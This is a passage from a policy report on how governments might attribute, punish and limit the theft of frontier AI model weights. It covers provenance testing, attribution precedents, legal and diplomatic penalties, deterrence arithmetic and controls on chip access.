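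The main test looks practical for developers, although these experiments used models with at most 12 billion weights and frontier models are far larger. The test works only if the developer kept an exact record of the order of its training data. An outside expert would need part of that record to check the result. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing only the order of public material, such as Wikipedia articles.

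### Distilled rivals and hidden copies

A low p-value shows that the suspect model is not independent of the developer's training run. A distilled model isn't independent either, because it was trained on text the original generated. Such text carries traces of the training order, which is why the text-only version of the test works. The main experiments used modified copies, so they show little about how strong those traces would be in a distilled rival model.

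| Test | What the developer needs | What it needs from the suspect | Could distillation cause a match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing weights | Its own weights | The full weights | Unlikely, if the rival started from different weights |
| Behavioral fingerprint | Its own weights, to design the prompts | Answers to those prompts; token probabilities help | Possibly |
| Planted mark | A mark planted before the theft | Answers to a few prompts | Depends on the mark |
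| Training order | An ordered record of its training data | Token probabilities or answers for many examples, or text alone for the expensive version | Possibly |

Comparing a suspect's model weights with the stolen ones is the best way to rule out distillation, but an intelligence agency would probably have to break into the suspect's network to get the suspect's weights. If the agency found the stolen file there, it would have little need for a statistical test.

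If a state runs the model only on its own closed network, investigators cannot query it. The state also has little reason to offer the model to the public. With fewer chips and customers than the developer, it would struggle to undercut the developer's prices, and if the model was unreleased, the developer could release it and win the customers back. Publishing the weights would earn no money. Selling access or publishing the weights would also prompt developers to tighten their security, which could prevent the state's next theft, and would let the developer enter its secret phrase and prove where the model came from.

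Provenance tests are most useful against criminals, ideological leakers and companies that sell access to a stolen model. If a careful state stole the weights, investigators might have only a few of the model's outputs, such as a fraudulent email or a piece of malware, and a person or another program may have edited them. Attributing most state thefts will depend on forensics and intelligence.

### The September 2026 advisory

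American agencies have already accused foreign AI companies of taking capabilities, though not weights, from American models. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory dated September 8, names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It accuses them of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

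Other sources support the accusation against the companies. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, told the US Senate in April that there was strong evidence of Chinese companies distilling American models. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic expressed high confidence in each attribution, based on IP addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched the Moonshot requests to senior employees' public profiles.

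Anthropic's evidence about the people and organizations involved is unusually detailed because distillers have to query a model repeatedly, and every request leaves a record with the developer. Someone who steals weights may need to copy the file only once. Outsiders also can't inspect Anthropic's records, and the company had an interest in the result, since the post presenting the evidence also argues for export controls on chips.

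The advisory isn't a fully independent second source. It repeats Anthropic's finding that MiniMax switched to a newly released Claude model within 24 hours, so the agencies evidently based at least part of their case on companies' findings. Their own intelligence may add a good deal, but readers can't tell how much.

The evidence about the Chinese government is much thinner. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the advisory presents no direct evidence that the state directed the distillation, and that it offers the government's awareness as an inference. If the agencies used "likely" in the standard sense, they thought there was a 55 to 80 percent chance that Beijing knew. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* said Chinese leaders tacitly encouraged the practice but did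 not direct it, which is a stronger claim than that they knew about it. A government accusing another of weight theft should expect others to overstate its claims, and could specify which claims it is not making.

The advisory also seems to get its dates wrong. It says DeepSeek distilled GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025, as Clark (2026) notes in *Import AI 465*, and the advisory itself dates R1 to early 2025. The agencies may have meant later updates to DeepSeek's models, or given the wrong dates. The main accusation doesn't depend on this, but an accused country can use such a mistake to cast doubt on the rest of the advisory.

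China rejected the whole document, and its foreign ministry told the United States to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). An accused state would issue a similar denial after a weight theft whether or not the accusation was true, so the denial should hardly change anyone's estimate of whether that state was responsible.

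The advisory suggests that American agencies are willing to publicly name Chinese AI companies and to use a developer's findings to do so. It came more than six months after Anthropic's post and nearly two years after the campaigns began. The advisory is poor evidence that the agencies could prove a government's role in a covert theft.

### Sony and Exchange

Two older hacking cases give a better idea of how long it takes a government to accuse another state in public.

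| Case | Discovery or disclosure | Public attribution by the US government | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures | November 24, 2014 | December 19, 2014, to North Korea | 25 days |
| Microsoft Exchange Server | March 2, 2021 | July 19, 2021, to hackers affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security | 139 days |

The hackers who attacked Sony Pictures destroyed data on thousands of its computers, published employees' emails and threatened cinemas over *The Interview*, a comedy about killing North Korea's leader. The FBI blamed North Korea and said the malware and servers resembled those used in earlier North Korean attacks, but withheld some evidence to protect its sources. Some private researchers suspected a former employee instead. The following month, the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had been inside North Korean networks since 2010, which would explain the government's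 confidence. In September 2018, nearly four years after the attack, prosecutors released a 179-page complaint against a North Korean programmer.

In the other case, hackers used unknown flaws in Exchange, Microsoft's email server software, to break into tens of thousands of organizations. On the day it disclosed the flaws, Microsoft blamed a group it called Hafnium, which it said was state-sponsored and operated from China. The US government took another 139 days to name the ministry, in a statement coordinated with allies. Even then, allies described the government's role differently. The European Union only urged China to act against hacking from its territory.

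These times are measured to the public statement, and officials may have been convinced much earlier. A quiet weight theft would probably look more like the Exchange case than the Sony case, because the thief would make no threats and publish nothing, and investigators might not discover the intrusion for months. If the NSA or an ally already had access to the thief's network, attribution could be much faster.

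### Speed, certainty and secrecy

A thief could plausibly use a stolen model for reliable attacks within weeks, so a government that waits 139 days to form a view will be too late for some decisions. Officials need a provisional answer within days, for example to decide which software and likely victims to protect first. A wrong guess at that stage wastes some effort, but a wrong public accusation is far worse because the innocent state may retaliate while the real thief goes on using the model. If officials accused a state whenever they were 84 percent sure, about one accusation in six would be wrong.

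A government should separate its internal judgment about who was responsible from its public one. In the first week, analysts could write down a probability for each of the three questions, along with the evidence behind it and the best case for another culprit, and revise it as evidence arrives. Ministers would then choose how sure they must be before they speak publicly. Officials can rehearse that choice, which should depend partly on the penalties to follow. A government could also name the hackers or their organization first and wait until it knows more to say who gave the order.

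Waiting to attribute the theft is harder if it becomes public. A listed developer may have to disclose it within days, and journalists will ask who did it. Officials can decline to answer if they and the developer have agreed that neither will name a suspect alone. Companies sometimes do so, as Microsoft did in its same-day statement about Hafnium, and a developer's accusation could push the government into a position it isn't ready to defend.

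The best evidence may be the hardest to publish. If an agency has planted software in the thief's network, revealing what the software collected could lead the thief to find and remove it. Keeping that access is probably worth more than a convincing public attribution, at least in the first months.

Governments can offer some proof without exposing a secret source. They can publish the forensic traces from the developer's network, since the thief already knows it was there, and show the secret evidence to a few allies who can join the accusation. The public would still have to take part of the case on trust, as it did after the Sony hack. Developers can reduce how much must be taken on trust by planting identifying marks in their models and recording the order of their training data before a theft.

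## Diplomatic, legal and financial penalties

A government that is confident enough about who stole the weights can punish the theft. Penalties can make the next theft less attractive, though they won't bring the weights back or stop the thief from running them. A government can also bargain with a penalty it has threatened but not yet imposed.

### The available instruments

The United States already has the legal power to take every step in this table except the EU's sanctions. Where the table names no case, the time listed is a rough estimate of how long the step would take once officials had the evidence.

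| Instrument | Legal basis | Speed | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private warning | None needed | Hours | The other government's leaders |
| Public accusation with allies | None needed | 25 days after the Sony hack, 139 after the Exchange hack | The accused state's reputation |
| Expulsion of diplomats | Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations | Days | Spies under diplomatic cover |
| Indictment | Economic Espionage Act; Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Months to years | People who live in or travel to a cooperating country |
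| Asset-blocking sanctions | International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) | Days under an existing order, weeks under a new one | Anyone with American property or a need for dollars |
| Trade-secret sanctions | Protecting American Intellectual Property Act (PAIPA) | Weeks to months | Thieves, buyers, brokers and their executives |
| Entity List | Export Control Reform Act | Weeks to months | Companies that need American goods or technology |
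| EU cyber sanctions | EU rules from 2019 | Months to years | People and organizations with money in the EU or a wish to travel there |

A government can send a private warning on a provisional judgment about who was responsible, since a mistake does little lasting damage. Expelling diplomats is riskier. A government can do so without giving a reason, but the other state usually expels as many in return. After a weight theft, the United States could lose some of the intelligence officers best placed to learn what the thief is doing with the model.

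Prosecutors who indict someone must be ready to prove the case in open court, which may expose secret sources. China and Russia don't hand over their hackers, but an indictment still limits where the accused can safely travel. In 2018 Belgium arrested Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, and extradited him to the United States, where a judge sentenced him to 20 years for trying to steal jet engine secrets. He returned to China in a prisoner exchange in 2024.

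Under IEEPA, once the president declares a national emergency over a foreign threat, the Treasury can block the property of those responsible and forbid Americans to deal with them. Many foreign banks also avoid them, because the banks need access to dollars. An AI company with customers and suppliers abroad has far more to lose from this than a military hacking unit does. A 2015 executive order already covers hacking that takes economic resources for commercial advantage. *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, an article in the online law journal Just Security, recommends a new order written for frontier AI. Drafting it before a theft would let officials decide whether it covers a state that wants the model for its army.

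PAIPA suits weight theft particularly well. It applies to foreign companies and individuals who knowingly took part in or benefited from a significant theft of American trade secrets, if the theft seriously threatens national security or the economy. King & Spalding's client alert *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) explains that once the president identifies a company, he must impose at least five of twelve listed sanctions. If he identifies an individual, he must block that person's property and deny them a visa.

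The government first used the law on February 24, 2026, more than three years after its enactment, when the State Department sanctioned the Russian broker Operation Zero, its owner and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates. Peter Williams, a manager at an American defense contractor, had sold the broker eight components of hacking tools for cryptocurrency. A court sentenced him to 87 months in prison. The case is the closest precedent for an insider who sells model weights, and it shows that the law can reach a buyer who did not carry out the theft.

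It is less certain that PAIPA covers distillation, because no court has settled whether a model's outputs are trade secrets. *AI Distillation Attacks*, by the American think tank IAPS, nevertheless recommends considering the law's use against distillers. Model weights that are expensive to produce and kept secret by their owner are a much more typical trade secret.

Adding a company to the Entity List requires less proof than a criminal case. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, can list a company if it has "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts". In November 2026 it added the Singapore company Megaspeed and six others because of a "significant risk" that they would divert advanced chips. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the rule does not say they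 had done so. Suppliers now need a license to sell these companies any item covered by American export rules, and officials will review applications with a presumption of denial.

Listed companies can evade the restrictions by setting up new subsidiaries, as some Chinese technology companies have done within weeks. A US rule meant to prevent this extends the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies, but the government suspended it until November 2026 as part of a trade truce with China. Officials planning a response need to check whether the rule is in force.

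The EU can punish cyberattacks with asset freezes and travel bans, but only if all 27 member governments agree. It first used these powers in July 2020, partly in response to the WannaCry attack more than three years earlier.

### What the United States has prepared against distillation

American officials and lawyers have planned penalties for distillation in more detail than for weight theft, so those plans are the nearest template. On April 23, 2026, the White House's science office issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, accusing entities based mainly in China of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In it, the government promises to share information with AI companies, help them coordinate their defenses and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable, but doesn't commit to any penalty. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the State Department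 reportedly told its diplomats the next day to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message.

The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, a bill in Congress, would go further. Representatives Huizenga and Moolenaar introduced it on April 15, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43 to 0 after a session on April 22, according to IAPS. It had apparently not become law by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to pass it.

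As introduced, the bill would give the government 180 days to identify the companies responsible and the countries they operate from. Within 210 days, the Entity List committee would vote on whether to add companies that carried out attacks after that first assessment. The State Department would publish a list of attackers, and the president would be allowed, but not required, to block their assets. Just Security favors leaving the choice to the president, because a government can offer to withhold a sanction only if the law doesn't make that sanction mandatory.

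The bill might not cover the theft of weights, despite its title. It defines a "model extraction attack" as unauthorized querying of a model to replicate, develop, train or improve another one. Someone who breaks in and copies the weights file doesn't need to query the model, and may run the stolen copy without training another model. The bill's opening statement mentions weights, so its sponsors probably didn't intend this gap, which Congress could close by adding a few words to the definition. Others want to narrow the bill, including Maldonado (2026), who argues in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* that it could discourage legitimate research.

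The escalation plan in Just Security has three phases. The Commerce Department would first add DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List. The president would then issue the new emergency order, which would let the Treasury sanction individual executives, engineers and sellers of fraudulent accounts, and stop American cloud companies from supplying the three laboratories with training capacity. If the laboratories still didn't change their conduct, the Treasury would block all their assets and could sanction foreign companies that kept helping them. At each phase, the government would state which steps would earn relief, such as dismantling the fraudulent accounts. The article argues that starting with the harshest sanctions would invite retaliation and waste leverage.

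Part of this plan doesn't apply to weight theft. A distiller can earn relief from penalties by stopping, but a thief has already copied the weights, so relief would have to depend on something else, such as how the thief handles the copy.

### What has been imposed, and China's answer

So far the United States has threatened more penalties than it has imposed. In July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot of improperly using Nvidia chips and Anthropic's Fable model to create its Kimi K3 model, and threatened sanctions, according to Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* (2026). In September the NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported that, as of October 15, Washington had put none of them on the Entity List over distillation. The Megaspeed listing in November concerned chips. Another bipartisan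 bill, described in October in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026), would have the government write advice for defenders.

Washington had the legal power to penalize Chinese technology companies but chose not to use it. In 2025 an interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List. The administration then held off to avoid a quarrel with Beijing, according to a Reuters report summarized by Stan (2026) in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. It could hold off for the same reason after a weight theft. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that trade talks protect their companies from penalties that American agencies already consider justified.

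China's government denies that its companies relied on distillation. In a July 27 statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), the Ministry of Commerce points to the very short interval between the release of American and Chinese models. That is weak evidence, since MiniMax switched to distilling a new Claude model within a day of its release. The ministry also accuses the United States of a double standard, saying that many American companies distill Chinese models.

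Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, used text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to help train its Inkling model, according to Asia Times. Moonshot gives Kimi K2.5 away, whereas the accused companies used fraudulent accounts to get around Anthropic's restrictions.

The ministry threatened to take "all measures necessary" against any action that substantially harms China's interests. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China warned of countermeasures again in September 2026. American AI companies sell little in China, so Beijing can't do much to them directly. Just Security expects Beijing to restrict exports of critical minerals instead. The United States has little capacity to separate heavy rare earths, which manufacturers need for strong magnets. Building stockpiles before a theft would make the US government's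 threats more believable.

### Have penalties worked?

In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets to benefit its companies. The United States had charged five Chinese military officers with such hacking in 2014. A few weeks before the two presidents met, American newspapers reported that the United States was preparing sanctions on Chinese companies.

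Chinese hacking of companies then fell, but the agreement may have contributed little to the decline. FireEye, an American security company, tracked 72 groups that it suspected of operating from China. It counted about 60 break-ins by these groups in February 2013 and fewer than 10 in May 2016. The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. Xi was also reorganizing the military and cracking down on corruption, which probably stopped some officers from hacking for private profit. Some hackers may simply have become harder to detect. In November 2018, Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said that China had gone well beyond the agreement's limits.

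American pressure probably contributed to a real but temporary decline. A two-year pause would still be valuable for model weights because they become outdated faster than most trade secrets.

The response to the SolarWinds hack is less encouraging. In December 2020, FireEye revealed that hackers had hidden malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' network-management software. About 18,000 customers received the update, and the hackers used it to get into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. On April 15, 2021, the United States blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. The United States also expelled ten Russian officials, sanctioned six Russian technology companies and barred American banks from buying new Russian government bonds directly from the state. Russia expelled ten Americans.

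That October, Microsoft reported that the same hackers had targeted more than 140 technology resellers and service providers since May, the month after the penalties. In January 2024, it disclosed that they had also broken into the email accounts of some of its senior leaders. The penalties didn't stop the SVR, though they may have prevented something worse. Spying on foreign governments is the SVR's job, and a state that considers a frontier model essential to its security would probably be just as hard to deter.

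The Entity List has also had limited success against AI developers. Commerce listed the Chinese company Zhipu AI in January 2025. The company, now called Z.AI, appears in the September 2026 advisory and makes GLM 5.3, the free model that is as capable as Mythos 5, according to ai.rud.is. Zhipu might have advanced faster without the listing, but it still approached the frontier.

Penalties look more useful against individuals within reach of the courts. In 2022 and 2023 Linwei Ding, a Google engineer in California, copied more than 1,000 confidential files about its AI chips and supercomputers to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. The files described how Google builds its computing systems and did not include model weights.

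The conviction came more than three and a half years after the first upload, far too late to limit what anyone did with the files. But prison is a much greater threat to an employee thinking of stealing weights than an indictment is to a foreign government. Deterring employees also helps against states, which may need an insider to get past good technical defenses.

### How large a penalty would have to be

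A thief who weighs gains against losses will go ahead if the theft is worth more than the penalty multiplied by the chance of suffering it. If a theft is worth $5 billion and punishment is 70 percent likely, the penalty must exceed $5 billion ÷ 0.7, or about $7.1 billion, to deter it.

A 70 percent chance of punishment is optimistic, because the victim has to notice the theft, identify the thief and then decide to act. If the chances of these three steps are 50, 60 and 50 percent, the chance of punishment is 15 percent, and the penalty would have to exceed $33 billion.

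| Chance of punishment | Penalty needed if the theft is worth $5 billion | Penalty needed if the theft is worth $3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 70 percent | $7.1 billion | $4.3 billion |
| 40 percent | $12.5 billion | $7.5 billion |
| 15 percent | $33 billion | $20 billion |
| 5 percent | $100 billion | $60 billion |

A penalty of $33 billion would probably have to hit whole sectors of a country's economy, and the other state could retaliate on a similar scale. Better logs and provenance marks raise the chance of punishment, so a smaller penalty is enough to deter theft. Defenders can also lower the value of the theft, for example by fixing software the model could attack. The last two columns differ in that value.

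All these amounts are invented, and no government can put an exact value on a model it wants for its security. The calculation still shows how punishing one theft affects the next. The first thief keeps the gain, but other states see that the victim detected the theft, identified the culprit and acted, so they raise their estimate of the risk. If the victim threatens sanctions and does nothing, they lower it. A threatened penalty also deters only to the extent that it adds to the harm the thief already expects. DeepSeek has reason to expect an Entity List designation for other conduct, so the threat of one gives it little extra reason not to steal.

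### Spying and international law

No treaty plainly forbids peacetime espionage, and nearly every state that can spy does so. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 study by a group of international lawyers, concluded that cyber espionage does not in itself break international law, although the way a state carries it out may. Governments disagree about which methods are illegal. France holds that breaking into its computer systems violates its sovereignty, while Britain does not accept a separate rule on sovereignty in cyberspace.

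This uncertainty matters less for ordinary penalties. A state may take unfriendly but lawful steps, which lawyers call retorsion, such as expelling diplomats or refusing to sell its technology. It needs to show that the other state broke international law only if it wants to respond with countermeasures, which would otherwise be illegal. Most of the instruments in the first table count as retorsion, but sabotage would be much harder to justify.

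The accuser's own spying is a bigger political problem. In 2014, newspapers published documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, showing that the agency had broken into the servers of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. American officials say that they spy to protect national security and don't pass secrets to American companies. The 2015 agreement reflects this distinction, but stealing a frontier model could serve either national security or commercial purposes. A state could say it took the weights to defend itself against American hacking, a purpose the agreement permits. The United States would have a stronger case if it could show that the state had given the weights to a commercial AI company, so investigators should look for evidence of that.

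### Asking the thief to guard the copy

A government could also use the threat of penalties to influence what happens to the stolen weights. It would ask the thief to protect its copy from a second theft, share it with nobody else, and keep safeguards on any version that many people can use. It could demand that the thief delete the weights, but nobody could verify that every copy was gone.

Pakistan's nuclear program is a partial precedent. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer working in the Netherlands, took designs for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeals court overturned the verdict on a technicality. Pakistan used the designs in its nuclear weapons program, and Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The *New York Times* reported in 2007 that the United States had spent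 almost $100 million since 2001 helping Pakistan guard its weapons. Pakistan accepted the help but restricted American access to its sites, partly because it feared revealing where the weapons were.

By then the centrifuge designs had spread. After a weight theft, the victim would have to send a custody request within days, preferably in private before any accusation, because a state that has publicly denied having the weights can't easily promise to guard them. The thief would also have good reason to refuse the victim's security software, so the victim could offer only advice.

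A state that stole weights would probably guard them anyway. It might agree not to spread them abroad but still want to share them with its own companies. It would almost certainly remove the model's safeguards for its own hackers, but for everyone else it could keep the model's refusals to help with biological weapons, since an epidemic could kill its own people.

Two governments could each promise to protect every frontier model in their possession, however they obtained it, so the thief wouldn't have to confess. China's Ministry of Commerce has called for more dialogue on AI. Just Security proposes exempting AI safety talks from any Entity List restrictions, which would keep a channel open.

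The victim can check only part of such a promise. If a provenance test links a public model to the stolen one, and the victim can rule out a leak from its own developer or a different thief, it could impose the penalties it had held back. The victim probably couldn't detect quiet sharing or the removal of safeguards inside the thief's country.

A custody deal may also encourage more theft. Suppose a government threatens an $8 billion penalty and other states think it 70 percent likely. The expected cost is $5.6 billion, enough to deter a theft worth $5 billion. If they expect to bargain the penalty down to $5 billion, the expected cost falls to $3.5 billion, which is less than the theft is worth. The government can limit this effect by keeping prosecutions and expulsions out of the bargain and trading only the further sanctions it has threatened. A deal is probably still justified for a model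 that could help many people build biological weapons, but it is hard to justify if anyone will be able to download an equally capable model within a few months.

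## Limiting the computing power available to run the stolen model

A state that steals a model needs chips to run it, and each chip can produce only so much output per second. Other governments can therefore limit how much the state gets from the model by restricting its access to chips, even if penalties don't change its behavior. How much this helps depends on what the state wants the model for.

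### From chips to working copies

To produce one token, a chip does about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each active parameter. Active parameters are essentially the weights the model uses for that token, which in many large models are only a fraction of the total.

Suppose the stolen model has 200 billion active parameters, so each token takes 4 × 10¹¹ operations. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but it spends much of its time idle, waiting for data. At 30 percent of its top speed, it does 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and produces 750 tokens a second. If each copy of the model produces 25 tokens a second, several times faster than most people read, one chip can do the arithmetic for 30 copies.

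Limited memory usually lowers the number of copies each chip can run. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so a 2-terabyte model needs 25 of them just to store its weights. Each task also needs memory for the text the model is working on. If a long task takes 5 gigabytes, a group of 32 linked chips can hold the weights and 112 tasks, which is 3.5 copies per chip instead of 30.

| Chips | Simultaneous copies, by arithmetic alone | Simultaneous copies, with the memory limit |
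|---|---|---|
| 320 | 9,600 | 1,120 |
| 10,000 | 300,000 | 35,000 |
| 100,000 | 3 million | 350,000 |

The thief can recover some of the difference by compressing the weights or using newer chips, which have more memory. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size would make room for 412 copies on each group of 32 chips. The model in this example is hypothetical because frontier developers rarely publish the size of theirs, but the gap between the two columns shows why a count of operations per second can be misleading.

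### What different uses require

A few hundred chips may be enough for hacking. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to take over the UK AI Security Institute's hardened test network. If each attack occupied one copy of the model for that long, 320 chips could carry out about 1,700 attacks a day, probably more than an intelligence service could follow up on. A small team using the model to work on a biological weapon would need even fewer chips, since only a handful of people would be asking it questions.

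At $30,000 to $40,000 each, 320 H100s would cost roughly $10 million to $13 million. Export controls raise the price, but a state could still afford them. Downing (2026) reports in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that a rack of Nvidia's newer B300 chips cost $2.8 million on the black market in November 2026.

Supplying a whole economy would take far more chips. If 100 million people each used 20,000 tokens a day, the model would have to produce about 23 million tokens a second. That would take 31,000 chips if arithmetic speed were the only limit and about 265,000 with the memory limit included. Busy hours would require more. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at one data center in Inner Mongolia to run its models, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

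A state that used copies of the stolen model to automate AI research would need chips to run the copies and more chips to run the experiments they design. Running more copies does not shorten an experiment that needs 1,000 chips for a week. A state short of chips would therefore soon have more ideas than it could test.

Chip controls can slow a thief's AI research and limit how many companies it can supply, but they will hardly affect its hacking, so officials should not delay emergency patching even if the suspected thief is short of chips.

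### How much computing power China has

Analysts usually count China's compute in H100-equivalents, meaning the number of H100s that could do as many operations per second. The newsletter ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up four sources.

| Source | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
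| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

The total is about an eighth of the world's AI compute. A companion article estimated how much China's laboratories need to train and run their models, and also reached 2.8 million. The two writers shared their numbers only after finishing, but the second writer conceded in ChinaTalk that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

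*Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives a much lower share. It estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of global AI compute at the end of 2025. The figures differ mostly because Epoch AI leaves out smuggled and rented chips.

Even the higher estimate may understate how much computing power China has for running a stolen model. By April 2025 Chinese customers had bought about 1.5 million H20s, which Nvidia designed to comply with American export limits. The H20 is relatively slow at arithmetic, so ChinaTalk counts all of them as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. But its fast memory arguably makes it better than an H100 at running models. Counting each H20 as one H100 would raise China's total to about 4.1 million. The 320 chips in the hacking example are a tiny fraction of either figure.

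Smuggling is harder to measure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two estimates. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which describe the diversion of almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The second is of how much Chinese dealers sell. Together they give a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows whether investigators have found a tenth of the diverted chips or most of them.

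More recent evidence points to the upper part of that range or above it. In December, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) wrote in *No Red Flags* that their chip-research firm, SemiAnalysis, has data showing that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China. If most were recent Blackwell chips and each needed about 2 kilowatts including cooling, that would be about 750,000 chips, or 1.9 million H100-equivalents. The firm keeps much of its data for paying clients, and its figure probably includes chips that arrived in 2026. In September, by contrast, The Straits Times described the smuggling of Nvidia's best chips as modest.

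Chinese factories can't yet make up for a loss of foreign chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the largest Chinese maker, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Its main constraint is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made memory alone, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Running a large model depends heavily on memory, so controls on memory chips are especially relevant to limiting how much a stolen model can be run.

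### How soon each control takes effect

Most controls block new chips but don't remove the ones a country already has. Suppose a country has 2 million chips and expects to add a million a year. If the United States and its allies cut off 80 percent of the new supply, the country would have 9 percent fewer chips after three months than it would have had otherwise. The shortfall would be 27 percent after a year and 40 percent after two.

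Apart from the 90 days in the second row, the times in this table are estimates.

| Control | When it starts to matter | What it doesn't reach |
|---|---|---|
| Revoking export licenses | Days, for chips that haven't shipped | Chips already delivered |
| Remote-access rule | At once for new chips, 90 days for existing rentals | Chips inside China and small rentals |
| Action against smugglers | Weeks to months | Chips already smuggled |
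| Location checks on chips | Years, for the most part | Older chips and chips kept offline |
| Limits on chipmaking equipment | Months for parts and repairs, years for new factories | Chips already made |
| New powers in the annual defense bill | Months after the bill becomes law | Depends on the power |

Revoking export licenses is quick, but there may be little to revoke. In January 2026 the United States began reviewing some sales of advanced chips to China case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them. The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) cap shipments of each product to China at half the volume American customers receive, and require buyers to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. But few of these chips seem to have arrived. Nvidia's chief executive has put the company's share of the Chinese market for AI chips at zero, according to Tom's Hardware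 (2026).

### The remote-access rule

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could usually rent restricted chips in a foreign data center without anyone needing a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, changed this with a rule that took effect on November 19. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a license if it knows its chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The rule also covers a data center that bought its chips for other customers and later takes on Chinese ones.

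Data centers that were already serving Chinese companies have 90 days to get a license, until February 17, 2027 according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Those that keep serving these companies without one may "face future export restrictions". That threat could matter even though the United States can't easily take back chips already in Malaysia, because their owner will probably want to buy the next generation.

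The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for US-based companies. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that, within weeks, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, data centers with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and banks had put related loans on hold. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI.

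But a thief could run the stolen model with less computing power than BIS counts as "significant." The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 does about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it counts as roughly 16,000 units. A data center can therefore provide Chinese companies with about 750 H100s before this control applies, more than twice as many as in the hacking example.

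Data centers that work together as one system count as a single site. This matters a great deal for training, which needs thousands of chips in constant communication, but less for running a model, because each group of 32 chips in the example could work alone. Someone renting 750 chips at each of 20 unconnected data centers would have 15,000 in total, although finding 20 willing providers would be hard and might attract attention.

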